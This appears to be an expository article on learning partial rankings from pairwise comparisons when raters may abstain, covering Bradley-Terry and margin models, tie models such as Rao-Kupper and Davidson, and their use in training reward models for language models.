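# Learning partial rankings from pairwise comparisons when raters may answer "I can't decide"

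## What does "I can't decide" record, and what is a partial ranking?

In pairwise comparison, raters see items two at a time and pick the better one in each pair. A statistical model then combines the picks of many raters into a ranking of the whole set. Social scientists have long used the method in surveys, and developers of language models use it to find out which of two responses people prefer. Some surveys also let raters give a third answer, such as "I can't decide". Work on partial ranking deals with what an analyst can learn from that answer, and with rankings that leave some pairs unranked.

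In one survey of world universities, raters answered "I can't decide" about 15% of the time. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, had 340 raters from several countries compare 261 colleges on the website All Our Ideas. The site showed them random pairs and asked which college was more attractive to attend. Raters named a college in 9,409 of the 11,012 answers and clicked "I can't decide" in the other 1,603. An "I can't decide" answer is an abstention, whatever the rater's reason. A survey without this button uses forced choice, meaning that the rater must name one of the two items.

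### What a click on the button can mean

All Our Ideas lets a rater who clicks the button add a reason. Xu and colleagues list four of them, worded for surveys that compare ideas:

- "I like both ideas." Both items have a high value for this rater. She has not said how far apart they are.
- "I think both ideas are the same." This is the only reason on the list that states a tie, meaning that the two items have equal value, or so nearly equal that she cannot tell them apart.
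- "I don't like either idea." Both items have a low value, and again the distance between them is open.
- "I don't know enough about either idea." Here the rater describes her own knowledge. The two items could be very far apart.

An analyst who reads all these answers as ties will be wrong about some of them. Xu and colleagues treat the 1,603 abstentions as a single kind of answer, though they report that some raters chose "I can't decide" because they did not know one or both of the colleges. They attribute their method's weaker results on this survey to those answers.

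A respondent may also click "I can't decide" to skip to a different pair. In *Wiki surveys*, which presents the site All Our Ideas, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe a respondent who clicked it repeatedly until a favourite idea came up, and then voted for that idea. The site has since marked any vote immediately after an abstention as invalid. Salganik and Levy acknowledge that this rule also discards some honest votes.

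### Scores and the Bradley-Terry model

The 261 colleges form 33,930 pairs, about three times the number of answers in the survey, so most pairs never came up at all. To rank them anyway, an analyst gives each item a score, a number s that represents its value, and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. In the Bradley-Terry model the chance is the logistic function of the gap:

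P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = sᵢ − sⱼ

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored item wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so the analyst has to fix the zero point by convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. Salganik and Levy use the normal curve instead of the logistic function, giving a Thurstone-Mosteller model, and they note that in practice the two give nearly the same estimates.

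Analysts usually find the scores by maximum likelihood (the MLE in Xu and colleagues' title is a maximum likelihood estimate), which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose college A beats college B in 8 comparisons out of 10. If A's chance of winning each comparison is p, the probability of that particular sequence of answers is p⁸(1 − p)². This is about 0.0010 if the gap between the two scores is 0, 0.0059 if the gap is 1, and 0.0051 if it is 2. The probability peaks at about 0.0067 when p = 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39.

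Suppose that B beats a third college, C, in 6 comparisons out of 9. The gap between B and C that best fits these results is ln 2, about 0.69. Nobody has compared A with C, but the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to ln 8, so the model predicts that A would beat C 8 times in 9. A survey can therefore produce a complete ranking even if it has fewer answers than pairs. However, this calculation uses only wins and losses, so it leaves out abstentions.

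### Total orders, rankings with ties and partial orders

Sorting items by score normally gives a strict total order. No item is above itself, two items can't both be above each other, and the relation is transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. A total order also ranks one item above the other in every pair. With four colleges, the order A, B, C, D ranks all six pairs.

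In a ranking with ties, items can share a place. For example, A might come first, B and C second, and D last. Ties that mean exact equality are transitive, so if B equals C and C equals another college, E, then B equals E.

A partial order, also called a partial ranking, follows the same consistency rules as a total order but does not require every pair to have a winner. For example, the same four colleges could be consistently ordered with A above B, all three of A, B and C above D, and C unranked against both A and B. This is not a ranking with ties, because if C were equal to both A and B, then A and B would be equal, but A is above B.

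One simple way to make a partial order is to score the items and rank i above j only when sᵢ exceeds sⱼ by more than some threshold λ. Xu and colleagues prove that this produces a partial order for any scores and any positive λ. They call pairs within the threshold "incomparable" and describe them as too similar for either item to come first. Most philosophers would call such pairs ties or near-ties. In philosophy, two items are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equal either, for instance because each wins on a different criterion. A partial order doesn't distinguish the two cases, since both appear as a pair without a winner.

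### Telling a tie from incomparability

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish exact equality from other cases where neither item is better. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of item A. If A and B are exactly equal, A+ must be better than B, because it is better than A. So if neither A nor B is better, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equal.

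Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa and illustrates it with two careers. Suppose that neither a particular career as a corporate lawyer nor one as a philosopher is better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it doesn't seem to follow that the legal career is now better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra $1,000 would have made the legal career better.

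One objection is that one of the careers may really be better, or the two really equal, without anyone being able to tell. Chang first answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tasted both drinks and is the authority on which she likes more, so there seems to be nothing left for her to find out. A sceptic could accept this for drinks but still put the difficulty of comparing careers down to ignorance, since nobody has that kind of authority about careers.

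Chang has a further argument that doesn't require a verdict on any particular pair. It assumes that one extra dollar of salary can never turn a career from worse than another into better than it. Suppose a law career pays so badly that it is worse than the philosopher's, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. At some salary along the way, it must be neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the law career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise could turn it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption.

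Chang argues later in the paper that vagueness in the word "better" does not explain this case, although it resembles the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. In a later paper, she agrees that the small-improvement argument does not establish incomparability on its own, since it is also consistent with vagueness. She thinks many of these pairs are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The dispute matters less for ranking than for ethics, because on either view a partial order leaves the pair unranked and the analyst cannot give the two items equal scores.

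Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from behaviour. If a person's preferences cover every pair, an observer can infer them from her choices. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, notes that this is more complicated when some options may be incomparable. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, reject the common belief that choices can only reveal complete preferences. They weaken a standard consistency axiom of choice theory and show that an observer may then be able to distinguish an indifferent person from an indecisive one.

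The test has another weakness in a survey, because real raters don't notice every difference. Suppose all values lie on one scale and a rater states a preference only when the gap exceeds 1. A scores 0, B scores 0.9 and the improved A+ scores 1.1. She prefers A+ to A (a gap of 1.1), but abstains between A and B (0.9) and between A+ and B (0.2). Her answers fit the pattern of incomparability, even though a single scale explains them all. A larger improvement would help to distinguish the two cases. If she abstains between A and B, their scores differ by at most 1, so raising A by more than 2 must put it ahead of B by more than 1. If she still couldn't decide, one scale with a fixed threshold could not explain her answers, leaving random error aside. The college survey contains no improved versions of colleges, so its abstentions can't be tested with either a small or a large improvement.

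### Four ways to handle an abstention

An analyst can discard abstentions, count each one as half a vote for each item, prevent them by forcing raters to choose, or model them as a third outcome.

Salganik and Levy discard "I can't decide" answers. Their statistical model covers only votes, and they mention including these abstentions as a possible extension. One of their surveys, run for the New York City Mayor's Office, asked residents for ideas to make the city greener and drew 31,893 responses, of which 3,178 were abstentions. They also discarded 2,027 votes because they followed an abstention, so about 16% of all responses were left out of the estimates.

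An abstention can be counted as half a vote for each side, as a chess tournament counts a draw. This makes sense if the rater would otherwise have picked at random. In the example of colleges A and B, if five more raters abstain, discarding their answers leaves the score gap at 1.39. Counting half-votes instead changes the record to 10.5 against 4.5 and reduces the gap to 0.85.

Under forced choice, the same five raters have to pick a college, and the gap depends on their picks. It would rise to 1.87 if all five chose A and fall to 0.13 if all five chose B. Salganik and Levy see a merit in making people choose, at least in policy and planning, where money is limited and a respondent who likes everything equally is of little help. But the data then don't distinguish raters who had a preference from those who just picked something.

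Letting raters abstain can change who wins. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a study of how people allocate scarce kidneys in hypothetical cases, gives an invented example. Sixteen people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same people may abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people abstain. Y now wins by 5 to 4 if the analyst discards the abstentions, or by 8.5 to 7.5 if she splits them equally between X and Y. The example assumes that most of those who abstained would have leaned towards X if forced to choose. People who abstain only when they have no leaning would not behave this way.

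Modelling an abstention as a third outcome means giving it its own probability, alongside the probabilities that each item wins. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater abstains when the score gap, with noise added, is within a margin λ, and they estimate λ along with the scores. McElfresh and colleagues also model indecision as a separate response, and propose several alternative models in which people abstain because the options are too close, because both are bad or both good, or because each is better in some way. This approach keeps the information in an abstention, but the analyst has to make an assumption about why people abstain.

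### Comparisons in the training of language models

Developers use the same kind of data in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. They start with a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimize the language model against the rewards. A reward model is a network that gives each response a score r, and its basic training loss is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with the sign reversed. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l to the same prompt,

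loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and falls towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces r(y) with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the language model being trained gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant set by the developer. Both methods require a winner for each pair. If raters call two responses equally good, the developer therefore has to discard the pair, count it as half a win for each response, make the raters choose, or change the loss.

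## Can a partial ranking be learned when raters must always choose?

Forced-choice answers can still produce a partial ranking if the algorithm that combines them leaves a pair unranked when the evidence for either order is too weak. Researchers have defined "too weak" in several ways, and an unranked pair means something different under each definition.

### The α-cut

The simplest rule, the α-cut, ranks a above b if the estimated probability of that preference, P(a, b), is at least a threshold α, and drops all other preferences. In *Predicting Partial Orders*, Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010) estimate these probabilities by training the same ranking algorithm several times, each time on a random resample of the data. P(a, b) is the share of the resulting rankings that put a above b, with P(b, a) = 1 − P(a, b).

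The result may not be a partial order. Suppose that P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both 0.7, P(a, c) is 0.6 and α is 0.65. The cut keeps a above b and b above c but drops a above c, so the relation is not transitive. Ten rankings could produce these numbers: six with a > b > c, two with c > b > a, one with b > c > a and one with c > a > b.

Cycles are a worse problem. If three rankings are a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. An α-cut at 2/3 keeps all three preferences, which form a cycle.

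Cheng and colleagues fill in the missing preferences by taking the transitive closure, which means adding every preference that a chain of others implies. In the first example this adds a above c, even though its support of 0.6 is below the cut-off. Closure can't remove a cycle, so they also search for the smallest α at which no cycle remains. A smaller α keeps more preferences, so the result is the most complete ranking that is still consistent. The search ends at α = 0.5 in the first example, with all three items ranked, and at α = 1 in the second, with none ranked. Raising α further gives a more cautious ranking, and in their experiments this made the remaining preferences more accurate.

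Xu and colleagues object that this approach leaves the choice of α to heuristics and needs P for every pair of items, which takes too many comparisons. The second objection is strong if P comes directly from vote shares, but weaker if P comes from trained rankers, which can order pairs that nobody has compared.

The first objection is harder to answer because the smallest consistent α depends on where the rankings contradict each other, not on how similar two items are. Cheng and colleagues mostly assume that a complete order exists and that an unranked pair is one the algorithm could not order. They note that predicting real incomparability is a different task that would need different learning algorithms.

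### Models that rule out contradictions

The α-cut fails because the three probabilities in the example don't have to be consistent with each other. In *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) instead derive the probabilities from a single distribution over complete rankings. They prove that, for two standard distributions, keeping only the preferences whose probability exceeds a cut-off of at least 1/2 always gives a partial order, so no repair is needed.

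The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to e^s, where s is the item's score. For any two items this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so a probability above α is equivalent to a score gap above ln(α/(1 − α)), which is 0.62 for α = 0.65. The cut is therefore a fixed threshold on score gaps, which always gives a partial order. The numbers in the first example can't occur under this model. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.85, and two such gaps add up to 1.69, so P(a, c) would have to be 0.84.

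The Mallows model has one central ranking instead of scores. Other rankings become less probable the further they are from it, and distance can be measured, for instance, by counting the pairs that appear in the opposite order. Any preference with a probability above 1/2 agrees with the central ranking, so if the cut keeps a above b and b above c, the central order is a, b, c. The cut also keeps a above c if that preference is at least as probable as a above b. The rankings that put a above c are the same as those that put a above b, except that they include the order b, a, c instead of c, a, b. Swapping b and c turns each ranking with the order c, a, b into one with the order b, a, c that is at least as close to the central ranking, and so at least as probable. The argument requires that such a swap never increases the distance, which holds for most of the usual distance measures.

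This consistency limits which partial orders the models can produce. Four items can form partial orders of 16 different shapes. Plackett-Luce can produce 14 of them, and Mallows with the distance described above can produce only 4. One shape that Plackett-Luce cannot produce has A above B, B above C, and D unranked against all three. The gap from A to C would be more than twice the cut-off, so D could not be within the cut-off of both. An item that differs in kind from the other three could easily be unranked against all of them, so Plackett-Luce cannot represent some of the clearest signs of incomparability.

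In a test on 5,000 customers' rankings of ten types of sushi, the 2010 method could never rank more than about 40% of the pairs without contradiction. The new models could rank any share up to 100%, and they tended to be more accurate on the pairs they ranked. In an earlier summary of the work, *Label Ranking with Abstention*, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011) acknowledge that the models' strong assumptions may not hold in practice.

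### Ties that come from thin data

In *Learning when to rank*, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) criticise using a fixed cut-off on score gaps because it ignores how many comparisons each score is based on, and so doesn't show whether a gap is just noise. Their method produces rankings with ties, in which all items in a group share one score, from data that contain only wins and losses.

The method is Bayesian and starts with a prior, which gives every ranking a probability before any data are seen. For N items, the prior first picks the number of groups, with every number from 1 to N equally likely. It then picks the group sizes, with every list of that many sizes adding up to N equally likely, and assigns the items to the groups at random. With four items, a tie among all four has a prior probability of 1/4, while each of the 24 strict orders has 1/96. A second prior, on the scores, has the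 same effect as giving each group one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. The method then looks for the ranking and scores that are most probable under the two priors and the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

If college A wins 8 of 10 comparisons with college B, the tie scores higher than "A above B" by a factor of about 1.4, so the method ties them. If A wins 16 of 20, "A above B" scores higher by a factor of about 4.7. A wins 80% of the comparisons both times, but the result changes because the second case has more evidence.

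With many items, there are too many possible groupings to check them all. The algorithm starts with every item in its own group, repeatedly merges the two neighbouring groups whose merger helps most, and returns the best ranking it found, which may not be the best overall.

Morel-Balbi and Kirkley compared the method with the plain Bradley-Terry model on 21 datasets, including sports results, animal dominance contests and academic hiring. The partial ranking scored better on their measure of fit, which rewards simpler rankings, in 9 of the datasets, mostly those with few comparisons per pair. In one version of their men's international football data, with 2,204 entries and 7,438 matches, the method put all the entries in a single group. When they aggregated the same matches over the decade, which left 288 entries, the method found six groups, and plain Bradley-Terry now scored better.

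In professional tennis, the method spread the 15 strongest players over three groups and put more than 84% of all players in the lowest one. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley attribute this to knockout tournaments, where the strongest players keep meeting each other and the rest play few matches. The players in the lowest group may differ a lot in skill.

Their simulations support the same conclusion. When 150 simulated players all had different strengths, the method still tied many of them, and with few matches this partial ranking scored better on the measure of fit than a complete ranking. The opposite error occurred in simulations with three real groups of similar strength and plenty of matches. The method found the groups correctly, but plain Bradley-Terry, which ranked all 50 players separately, scored better on the measure of fit. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about whether two items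 are really equal.

### Leaving disagreements open

Even with plenty of data, the order of a pair can remain in doubt if people disagree about it. In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) set a limit τ, below one half, on the share of people whose preference the ranking may contradict for any pair it ranks. Their method sorts items into tiers, ranks two items only if they are in different tiers, and ranks as many pairs as the limit allows. They describe items in the same tier as incomparable, unlike tied items in a ranking, which count as equivalent.

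For each pair of items i and j, the algorithm counts the people who do not prefer j to i. If their share exceeds τ, j may not rank above i, and the algorithm draws an arrow from i to j. Items on a loop of arrows must share a tier, and the remaining arrows determine the order of the tiers. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking is the best possible for the given τ and that it is unique.

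In their small example, five people rank four items. All five prefer both A and B to both C and D, so τ = 0 gives two tiers of two. Overruling one person singles out a winner, and overruling two gives a complete order. Raters can be much more divided in real data. The sushi rankings that Cheng and colleagues also used gave a complete order only at τ = 0.48. With five published rankings of 20 American law schools, requiring unanimity left 12 schools in the top tier, and Stanford and Yale still shared first place in the most detailed ranking that never overruled a majority.

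They also removed or reversed 10% of the individual preferences in each of five datasets. No pair in their selective rankings changed order, whereas every standard method they tested reversed some pairs on at least some of the datasets. Part of this advantage arises because selective rankings order fewer pairs, and a pair that falls into a shared tier does not count as reversed.

Raters can say that two items are equal, but the method treats that answer exactly like a missing one, as an objection to either order. It therefore rarely ranks one item above another when data are sparse. The college survey had fewer answers than pairs, so the method would almost certainly put all 261 colleges in one tier. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method impractical for large, sparse datasets. In a separate experiment on toxic conversations, they first dropped every "unsure" label,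 then trained a classifier on aggregated labels from five people.

### Setting a quota of undecided pairs

An organisation that can send doubtful cases to an expert may care mostly about how many there will be. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, let the user set the minimum share of pairs a ranker must decide, then minimise the errors on those pairs. They prove that the best policy is to leave undecided the pairs with the highest expected error. Their algorithm, BALToR, takes a trained ranker, estimates its chance of error on held-out pairs, and finds the cut-off that meets the user's minimum.

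For each pair, BALToR considers a win for either item or a tie. It calculates the probability of each outcome from the score gap, using a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone-Mosteller model extended to ties, and takes one minus the largest probability as the chance of error. A tie therefore counts as a decision, and its chance of error can be low. In one search dataset, about 72% of the pairs BALToR decided were ties, meaning that both documents had the same relevance grade. If ties are that common, the extended Bradley-Terry model gives a tie a probability of about 0.72 when two scores are equal. The chance of error is highest at a gap of around 1.8, where a tie and a win for the higher-scored item each have a probability of about 0.49. The pairs BALToR leaves undecided can therefore have larger score gaps than the pairs it calls ties.

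Ferrara and colleagues tested quotas from 99% down to 70% on four search datasets. Accuracy on the decided pairs rose as the quota fell, but leaving out pairs at random did not change it. The share of pairs decided on new data stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. However, BALToR did worse than leaving out pairs at random when the Bradley-Terry version measured uncertainty with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Ferrara and colleagues note that they assume a human can correctly break a tie when asked, which may not be true.

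### What forced choices cannot show

Forced choices can show where data are thin and where answers conflict, but not where a rater can't tell two items apart. Suppose 100 raters choose between A and B, and A wins 60 to 40. Perhaps 60 clearly prefer A and 40 clearly prefer B, or perhaps 20 clearly prefer A and the other 80 see no difference and pick at random, which on average adds 40 votes to each side. Both cases can produce the same votes, but an "I can't decide" button could have drawn no clicks in the first and 80 in the second.

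Asking each rater the same question several times would help separate these two cases, since people who guess will often change their answers. But if a rater picks A 60% of the time, her choices alone can't show whether she would state a weak preference or abstain if she could. Collecting more data doesn't help either, because with enough comparisons even a 51% share of the wins is convincing evidence that one item has the higher score, whether or not any single rater notices a difference.

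The answers therefore can't determine the cut-off. The analyst has to choose α, τ or the quota directly, or choose a prior that determines how much evidence it takes to separate two items. Xu and colleagues avoid this choice by letting raters abstain and estimating the cut-off from how often they do.

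## How does the margin model turn abstentions into a likelihood?

In the margin model, Xu and colleagues suppose that a rater perceives the score gap between items i and j, d = sᵢ − sⱼ, plus a random error ε. She names i if d + ε is above the margin λ and j if it is below −λ. Otherwise, the items look too close to her and she abstains.

Suppose λ is 1 and college A scores 1.5 more than college B. A rater whose error is −0.2 perceives a gap of 1.3 and names A. With an error of −0.8, she perceives a gap of 0.7 and abstains. She names B only if her error is below −2.5. The model uses the same margin for all raters and all pairs, and assumes errors are independent across answers.

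### The three probabilities

Let Φ(t) be the probability that the error is at most t. The rater names i when ε is above λ − d, names j when ε is below −λ − d, and abstains otherwise, so

P(i) = 1 − Φ(λ − d)

P(j) = Φ(−λ − d)

P(abstain) = Φ(λ − d) − Φ(−λ − d)

The three probabilities add up to 1. If errors are symmetric around zero, P(i) also equals Φ(d − λ). With λ = 0, the probability of abstaining is zero and the model describes forced choice.

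Each answer adds the logarithm of its own probability to the log-likelihood. If raters compared i and j and named i w times, named j l times and abstained t times, the pair contributes

w log P(i) + l log P(j) + t log P(abstain)

The analyst adds up the contributions of all pairs and looks for the scores and margin that maximize the total. The survey of 261 colleges has 261 unknowns, which are the margin λ and 260 of the scores. The remaining score follows from the others because the scores sum to zero.

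Xu and colleagues use three error distributions. The simplest is uniform on [−1, 1], which gives Φ(t) = (1 + t)/2. As long as |d| + λ is at most 1, the three probabilities are (1 + d − λ)/2 for i, (1 − d − λ)/2 for j, and λ for an abstention. The abstention probability doesn't depend on the score gap d, so a rater is just as likely to abstain between two very different items as between two equal ones. An abstention therefore gives information about the margin but none directly about the scores, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to learn from abstentions.

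If the errors are logistic, P(i) = σ(d − λ) and P(j) = σ(−d − λ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The rater abstains with the remaining probability, 1 − P(i) − P(j). With λ = 1 and two equal items (d = 0), she abstains 46% of the time and names each item 27% of the time. With the same λ and a gap of d = 2, she names the better item 73% of the time, abstains 22% and names the worse item 5%.

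Normal errors give the same formulas with the normal curve in place of σ, which extends the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The numbers need rescaling before they can be compared, because the logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8 and the standard normal has one of 1 (Agresti, 1992, *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*). With the margin of 1 and the gap of 2 each divided by 1.8, raters in the normal model abstain 42% of the time between equal items. At the rescaled gap, they name the better item 71% of the time, abstain 24% of the time and name the worse item 5% of the time. These percentages are close to those from the logistic model, so the choice between the two distributions matters little.

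The scores and the margin are relative to the size of the raters' errors. If the same raters became more careful and their errors halved, the fitted scores and margin would double. A margin of 1 in one survey and 0.5 in another therefore doesn't show that the first group needed a bigger difference before choosing.

### Fitting one pair by hand

In the earlier example, college A won 8 comparisons with college B and lost 2, and five more raters abstained. With a single pair, the logistic model can match these shares exactly by setting σ(d − λ) = 8/15 and σ(−d − λ) = 2/15. Then d − λ = ln(8/7) = 0.13 and d + λ = ln(13/2) = 1.87, so the gap d is 1.00 and the margin λ is 0.87. Discarding the abstentions gave a gap of 1.39, and counting them as half-votes gave 0.85.

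### Why the margin produces a partial order

Ranking i above j only when the gap sᵢ − sⱼ exceeds λ gives a partial order. No item is above itself, because its gap to itself is zero. Two items can't both be above each other, because if one gap exceeds λ, the reverse gap is negative. If i is above j and j is above k, the gap from i to k is the sum of those two gaps, so it exceeds 2λ and i is above k. This means that a single margin, like the Plackett-Luce model, cannot produce every partial order.

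The rule also describes a rater who makes no errors. If ε = 0, she names i exactly when d exceeds λ. Xu and colleagues call her an "oracle annotator". No such rater exists, and in a survey of many people the error term also includes real differences in taste, so she is best understood as having average taste and perfect perception.

With symmetric errors, P(i) exceeds one half if and only if d exceeds λ. The ranking therefore puts i above j exactly when raters would name i more than half the time, with abstentions counted in the total. At a gap of 0.9 and a margin of 1, raters name the better item 48% of the time, abstain 39% of the time and name the worse item 13% of the time. The pair stays unranked even though the better item wins by more than three to one among raters who choose.

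Agresti's main example shows such an order in real answers. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one ribbon to a strong preference for the other. They chose the middle answer, "no preference", in 43 of 300 comparisons. Agresti fitted a logistic model with a threshold between each answer and the next. The threshold between no preference and a mild preference, which corresponds to λ, was estimated at 0.37. The scores were 0.89 for ribbon 3, 0.24 for ribbon 5, 0.12 for ribbon 1, −0.20 for ribbon 2 and −1.05 for ribbon 4.

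Under the margin rule, ribbon 3 is above all the others and ribbon 4 is below them. Ribbon 5 is above ribbon 2, with a gap of 0.44, but ribbon 1 is unranked against both. No ranking with ties could reproduce this partial order. The order is not very secure, though, because ribbons 5, 1 and 2 did not differ significantly from each other when Agresti tested the differences under a closely related model.

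### Glenn and David, and Rao and Kupper

Statisticians used a margin for ties long before crowdsourcing. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David published a model with normal errors in 1960, and the thesis *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) sets out the same idea. The thesis points out that the Thurstone-Mosteller method assumes a judge can perceive every difference, however small. In its own model, the judge declares a tie whenever the difference between her responses to the two items lies between −t and t, so the threshold t is the margin. The thesis estimates t by least squares after transforming the data, rather than by maximum likelihood.

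Rao and Kupper published the logistic version in 1967. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that some judges' senses are too blunt to detect a small difference, and added a "threshold of sensory perception" to the Bradley-Terry model. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes their model as

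P(i) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + θγⱼ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)γᵢγⱼ / [(γᵢ + θγⱼ)(γⱼ + θγᵢ)]

where γᵢ is the strength of item i and θ is greater than 1. Setting γᵢ = exp(sᵢ) and θ = exp(λ), and dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by γᵢ, gives 1/(1 + e^(λ − d)), which is σ(d − λ). The formula for a tie is what remains after subtracting both chances of winning from 1. The logistic case of Xu and colleagues is therefore exactly the Rao-Kupper model, although they cite neither that paper nor Glenn and David's. Their own contributions are the general treatment of different error distributions and the use of the fitted margin to build a partial ranking.

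In Rao and Kupper's formula, the probability of a tie equals (θ² − 1) × P(i) × P(j), so for a fixed margin, one abstention affects the scores in the same way as one win for i plus one win for j. The two wins cancel out if the scores are equal; otherwise, the less expected win has the larger effect and the estimated gap shrinks. At a gap of 2 and a margin of 1, the slope of the log-likelihood shows that an abstention reduces the gap about 2.5 times as strongly as a vote for the better item increases it. For a vote for the worse item, the ratio is about 3.5.

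### Davidson's model

Davidson proposed a different extension of Bradley-Terry in 1970. It has no threshold and no account of what the rater perceives. The three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

P(i) : P(j) : P(tie) = γᵢ : γⱼ : ν√(γᵢγⱼ)

where ν is a positive number that makes ties more or less common. As Chen and colleagues explain, Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which in this setting requires the odds of i beating j to remain γᵢ to γⱼ whether or not a tie is possible. He then assumed that the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, that is, the square root of their product.

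The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models differ in which votes become abstentions when a survey adds an "I can't decide" button. Under forced choice, a gap of 2 gives the better item 88% of the votes and the worse item 12%. In the Rao-Kupper model with λ = 1, these shares fall to 73% and 5%, so the better item loses about a sixth of its votes and the worse item loses three-fifths. Many votes for the worse item came from raters who perceived a small difference in the wrong direction and who now abstain. In Davidson's model, both items lose the same fraction of their votes.

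The table compares the models after setting ν to 1.72, so that both give a 46% chance of abstaining between equal items. Each cell lists the percentages of answers that name the better item, abstain, and name the worse item. Some cells don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper (λ = 1) | Davidson (ν = 1.72) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 / 46 / 27 | 27 / 46 / 27 |
| 1 | 50 / 38 / 12 | 41 / 43 / 15 |
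| 2 | 73 / 22 / 5 | 57 / 36 / 8 |
| 4 | 95 / 4 / 1 | 80 / 19 / 1 |

Rescaling the gaps would remove only part of the difference between the two models. In the Rao-Kupper model, raters choose the worse item 5% of the time at a gap of 2, and they abstain 22% of the time. Davidson's model reaches the same 5% at a gap of 2.6, where it predicts 30% abstentions. An analyst with enough answers on both close and lopsided pairs could check which prediction is more accurate.

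Data from a single pair can't show whether the margin model or Davidson's model is right. In the example with 8 wins, 2 losses and 5 abstentions, both fit the shares exactly, but the score gap is 1.00 in the margin model and ln 4, or 1.39, in Davidson's. Discarding the abstentions gives the same gap as Davidson's model, because in that model they don't affect the odds between the two items. Whether discarding them distorts a score gap therefore depends partly on which model is right.

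The typewriter data don't show which model is best either, because 300 comparisons are too few to separate them. Agresti fitted three models for seven possible answers, which reduce to the Rao-Kupper, Glenn-David and Davidson models when there are three. He measured misfit with a statistic that should be near 53 if a model is correct. It was 49.8 for the Rao-Kupper type, 54.8 for the Glenn-David type and 48.2 for the Davidson type, so all three fit well.

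Davidson's model can produce a partial ranking too. Its ties are most likely when two items are equally strong, as Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The rule "rank i above j if raters would name i more than half the time" again becomes a fixed cut-off on the score gap, about 1.56 when ν is 1.72. But the analyst chooses this cut-off, whereas in the Rao-Kupper model the margin is part of the explanation for why raters abstain.

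Both models assume that, for a given score gap, every pair of items is equally likely to lead to an abstention. Butler and Whelan cite evidence that some chess players draw more than others, even allowing for their opponents' strength, and describe a version of Davidson's model that gives each player a separate tie parameter. The same problem could arise with colleges, since raters who have never heard of a college may abstain whenever it comes up, and a single margin cannot represent this.

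### Finding the best fit

With 261 unknowns, an analyst needs a computer to search for the best scores and margin. Such a search can stop at values that beat everything nearby but aren't the best overall. Xu and colleagues rule this out by proving that the negative log-likelihood is strictly convex in the scores and the margin together. This means it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, so at most one point is lower than everything around it. A standard method that keeps moving downhill will find that point from any start, if it exists.

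The proof requires the error density either to be flat, as in the uniform case, or to be symmetric around zero, fall off on both sides and have tails that thin out quickly enough. The logistic and normal distributions meet the second condition.

The log-likelihood is concave whenever the errors have a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards. For such a density, the logarithm of the probability of landing in an interval is a concave function of the interval's two ends. In the margin model, each answer corresponds to an interval of errors whose ends, such as λ − d, are sums and differences of the scores and the margin. Each answer therefore adds a concave term to the log-likelihood, and a sum of concave terms is concave. Orbán-Mihálykó, Mihálykó and Koltay use log-concavity as their general assumption for models of this kind. The log-likelihood may not be concave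 if very large errors are too common, as with the Cauchy distribution, whose density is not log-concave.

For the logistic case, Hunter had already proved the same result in 2004, provided that at least one comparison ended in a tie and the comparison graph is connected. In this graph, each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that raters have compared. The graph is connected if every item can be reached from every other along the lines. Xu and colleagues state their theorem without a condition on the data, but it needs one. If raters never compared any European college with any American one, an analyst could raise all the European scores and lower all the American ones without changing the probability of any answer.

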